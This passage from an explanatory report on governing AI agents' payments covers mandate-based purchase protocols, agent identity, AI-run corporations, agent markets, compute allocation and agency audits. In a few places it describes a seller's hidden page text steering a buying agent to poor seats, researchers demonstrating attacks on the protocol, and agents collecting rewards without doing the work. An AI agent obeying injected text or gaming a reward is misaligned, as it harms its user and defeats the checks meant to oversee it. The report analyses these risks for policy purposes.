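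A version released in April 2026 lets an agent pay while its user is away. Google gives the example of buying limited-run tickets as soon as they go on sale. Suppose Maria wants two concert tickets that go on sale on Friday morning, when she will be at work. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe the steps such a purchase would follow:

1. On Thursday, Maria's agent drafts two "open" mandates. One covers what it may buy (two seats at this concert) and the other what it may pay (up to $300).
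2. A separate approval screen, which doesn't run on a language model, shows her both mandates. She approves them, and her own digital key or one held by the agent's provider signs them. They name her agent's key, so no other agent can use them.
3. On Friday, the agent chooses two seats at $140 each, and the seller signs the final order.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for that order and signs them itself. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the order, so neither works for a different one.
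5. The company that manages Maria's payment options checks the signatures and the $300 limit, then issues a payment token for this purchase. The seller makes its own checks on the mandate for the tickets.
6. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token matches the order and settles the $280. The agent receives a receipt for the order and another for the payment.

Maria controls this purchase indirectly. If she had stayed online, she would have controlled it directly by approving the final order herself. In either case, AP2's specification treats the mandates and receipts as evidence for later disputes.

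The signatures prove what Maria approved, but not that she got what she wanted. Hidden text on the seller's page might lead her agent to judge two seats behind a pillar the best value. At $280, those seats would pass every check. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight high risk in at least one set-up. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

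The agent also drafts the mandate. If it wrote $900 instead of $300 and Maria tapped "approve" without reading, every later check would enforce the wrong limit. She could protect herself further by naming the exact seats, but then the agent couldn't switch to others if those sold out. A company faces the same trade-off. A monthly cap limits its losses but leaves the agent to decide which suppliers get the money, while a list of approved suppliers takes staff time to maintain.

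Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in securely. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would use Google's protocol and a similar one from Mastercard to develop specifications for agents' purchases. Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The members the article lists are all companies, so customers may have little say in the default limits.

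Agents already make many small payments without anyone approving each one. *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (Tomar, 2026) reports that x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for data and online services, had handled more than 165 million transactions by April 2026. This count doesn't show how much money moved or what limits the agents' owners had set.

### Whose agent is it?

A spending limit protects the agent's owner. Someone the agent has cheated needs to know who that owner is.

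Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a permanent digital name that no central authority controls. The agent could then collect signed credentials, such as a marketplace's statement that the agent had completed its past sales. A buyer could check the signature instantly, but could rely on the statement only as far as they trusted the marketplace.

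Such an identifier shows that the same key signed two messages, but not which person is responsible, and a fraudster can abandon one identifier and create another in seconds. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore sometimes also require proof of personhood, which shows that a distinct human is behind an account. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, while BrightID relies on their connections to people it has already verified. Either method could stop one person from posing as fifty, but neither necessarily supplies a name and address for a lawsuit. Iris scans also intrude on privacy, and people could rent out their credentials.

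### Companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues want the law to require a responsible owner. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and digital keys, so a bank could check within a fraction of a second whether an agent had authority to act for the A-corp.

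The owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's action. The A-corp couldn't avoid liability by arguing that an agent had exceeded its instructions, and a victim wouldn't have to work out which copy of an agent had done the damage.

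Arbel and colleagues also expect liability to influence the AI systems directly. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so paying damages would leave an A-corp less able to pursue its own. Its AI managers would therefore have reason to obey the law and to be careful about which agents they trusted. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Agents wouldn't need to feel fear or regret for this to work, but they would need to plan well enough to avoid losses, unlike the vending-machine agent that sold tungsten cubes below cost.

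The owners would normally have limited liability. If an A-corp with $10,000 in assets caused $200,000 of damage, the victim might recover only $10,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company. Careful businesses could also refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery robot would have no such choice. Compulsory insurance would help in such cases, but it would make every A-corp more expensive to run.

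Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because some people want anonymous agents and some businesses would rather not ask. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. Nobody has set up an A-corp. The nearest precedents are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise organisations governed partly by software.

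One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by helping AI systems accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits of automation would quite possibly go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and voters could keep them out of critical sectors. This is a fair answer as long as voters have power over very rich companies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect voters to lose that power.

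The objection is stronger because Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an owner might reward AI managers by letting them spend some of the A-corp's resources on goals of their own. Korinek worried that machines might keep part of the surplus for themselves, but here the owners would give it to them as pay. The owners could still take the assets out as dividends and close the company, but only if they were following it closely enough to want to.

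### Separate markets with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more concerned with what happens when large numbers of agents trade with each other. They suggest building agent markets that are partly sealed off from the human economy, perhaps with their own currency. A crash in such a market would do less damage outside it. The currency would also make it possible to give every user the same budget, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

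Suppose a university has 40 daytime hours and 100 night-time hours on a powerful computer, and three researchers want them. Each researcher's agent gets 100 credits. Ana needs quick answers, so one daytime hour is worth three night hours to her. Ben and Chloe run long jobs and don't mind when they run. The auctioneer adjusts the two prices until demand matches the hours available, at 2.5 credits for a daytime hour and 2 for a night hour.

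| Researcher | Equal split of both kinds of hour | Auction with equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Worth 73 night hours to her | 40 daytime hours, worth 120 |
| Ben | Worth 47 | 50 night hours, worth 50 |
| Chloe | Worth 47 | 50 night hours, worth 50 |

All three do better than if the university had split each kind of hour equally. The result also passes Dworkin's envy test, since nobody would rather have someone else's share. If the researchers had bid with their own money and Chloe had eight times as much as each of the others, she could have bought 112 of the 140 hours.

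Equal budgets don't guarantee equal bidding skill. If Ben's agent mistakenly spent all its credits on daytime hours and the other agents adjusted sensibly, he would get about 24 hours instead of 50, while Chloe would get 73. In Anthropic's classified-ads experiment, people with stronger agents had a similar advantage. People could also gain hours by creating fake accounts. If Chloe registered a second, imaginary researcher, she would get 70 hours and the others 35 each. Tomašev and colleagues want proof of personhood to prevent this.

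The separation is hard to maintain too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because people want hotel rooms and groceries from outside it. But if people can buy credits with dollars, the rich can buy larger budgets. A company that could rent out its computers for dollars also has little reason to accept credits, so the idea suits resources that a public body or employer already controls.

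Feeding America, a network of American food banks, has run a market like this without AI agents since 2005. It gives its members "shares" that they can spend only on bids for donated food, and members that serve more people in need get more shares. For AI agents, there are so far only proposed designs and a few early studies.

### Who should get the computing power?

Clark (2026), in *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, expects that there will be far too few computers to meet demand for at least the next few years. He asks whether societies should let market incentives determine what people use computers for or give some users preferential access, but he doesn't answer.

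Computing power is a promising thing for people to control because no agent can run without it. The reason to override the market is that the highest bidder isn't always the most useful one. Suppose an advertising company will pay $3 for an hour on a chip and a laboratory studying a neglected disease can pay only $1, though its work is worth $5 an hour to patients who have no money. In a market, the advertiser gets the hour. A government could pay the laboratory's missing $2 or require data centres to reserve some hours at $1. For a million hours, the subsidy would cost taxpayers $2 million, while the requirement would cost the data centres' owners the same amount.

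In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a modest version of this, a pilot that gives researchers computing time contributed by government agencies and companies.

Officials may also favour the industries with the best lobbyists, and a laboratory with cheap hours may resell them. Tomašev and colleagues would instead reward agents for progress towards a publicly chosen goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, without specifying how to achieve it. They concede that agents might find ways to collect the reward without doing the work. They also cite critics who find that efforts to organise economies around public missions tend to impose goals from above and pick winners.

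People can decide who gets the computers without controlling what agents do with them. For example, a laboratory could receive a million reserved hours of computing time and let its agents choose every experiment.

### Wider ownership

If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, as in Restrepo's model, one remedy is to make more people owners. The government could buy shares for a public fund, or give shares to citizens directly. Taxing companies and distributing the money, as Arbel and colleagues suggest for A-corps, would give people a similar income but no shareholder votes.

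A public fund that bought shares in AI companies would be expensive to set up. If the companies were worth $5 trillion, a 10% stake would cost the American government $500 billion, or about $1,900 for each of the country's 260 million adults. At a return of 5%, each adult would receive about $96 a year. The fund would pay far more if the companies later grew twentyfold in value, so it would work best if the government bought early, before anyone knew which companies would succeed.

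Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Residents can't sell their stake, so they can't trade future income for cash today. But they don't control the payment. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help with a budget shortfall.

Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at company meetings, though a stake that small rarely decides the outcome. Even a much larger fund would give citizens only indirect control, because its managers would vote on their behalf and might ask AI systems how to vote. Wider ownership would therefore do more to make up for lost income than for lost control.

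### Agency audits

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they have no comparable test for whether a model will leave people making fewer real decisions. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to test for this. The audits would track the trends Boudreaux suggested watching: how often people override an AI, how long they take to decide, and the range of decisions the AI handles.

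Tracking several trends together should make each easier to interpret. Suppose staff at a benefits office overrode 10% of their software's recommendations in one year and 4% two years later. The software may have improved. But if the time staff spent on each case also fell from 12 minutes to two, and the software had expanded from one kind of decision to six, it would look much more likely that staff had stopped checking.

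Auditors who examine a model at its release can't anticipate how every office will use it, so they would have to return. Someone would have to pay for the repeat audits and for records of decisions and response times. Auditors could detect agenda control only if those records included the options that the AI considered but didn't show. Managers might also manipulate override rates, for example by telling staff to override one case in ten. An audit can only reveal a problem, so a regulator or an employer would still have to act on it.

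### What have governments adopted?

Much of the binding law that applies to agents predates them, and some of it helps machines act alone. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the contract if the program gave them no chance to correct the mistake. The Act gives no similar right to someone whose own agent made the mistake.

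The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by use. It will require high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to let people overrule or stop them, but this requirement hadn't taken effect by late 2026. An agent that orders office paper would probably fall outside the requirement, however much it spent.

Singapore has done more than most countries to address agents specifically, but mainly through guidance. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework that advises organisations to limit agents' access and powers in advance and to keep people accountable for them. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do. According to Tomar, a government-led trial of agents there found that identity, authentication, permissions and user control needed work, and authenticated agents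 have also made live payments in Singapore.

Singapore also brought researchers and companies together in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting report (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable and being able to interrupt it. Methods for managing many agents at once are less mature. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the report, but it describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, which voluntary guidance does little to provide.

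Payment systems could enforce limits on agents without waiting for new laws. Tomar cites reports from July 2026 that the National Payments Corporation of India is developing a protocol for authorising agents on UPI, India's instant payment system, which handles more than 20 billion payments a month. The design isn't final, but UPI could reject any agent's payment that lacked a user's authorisation.
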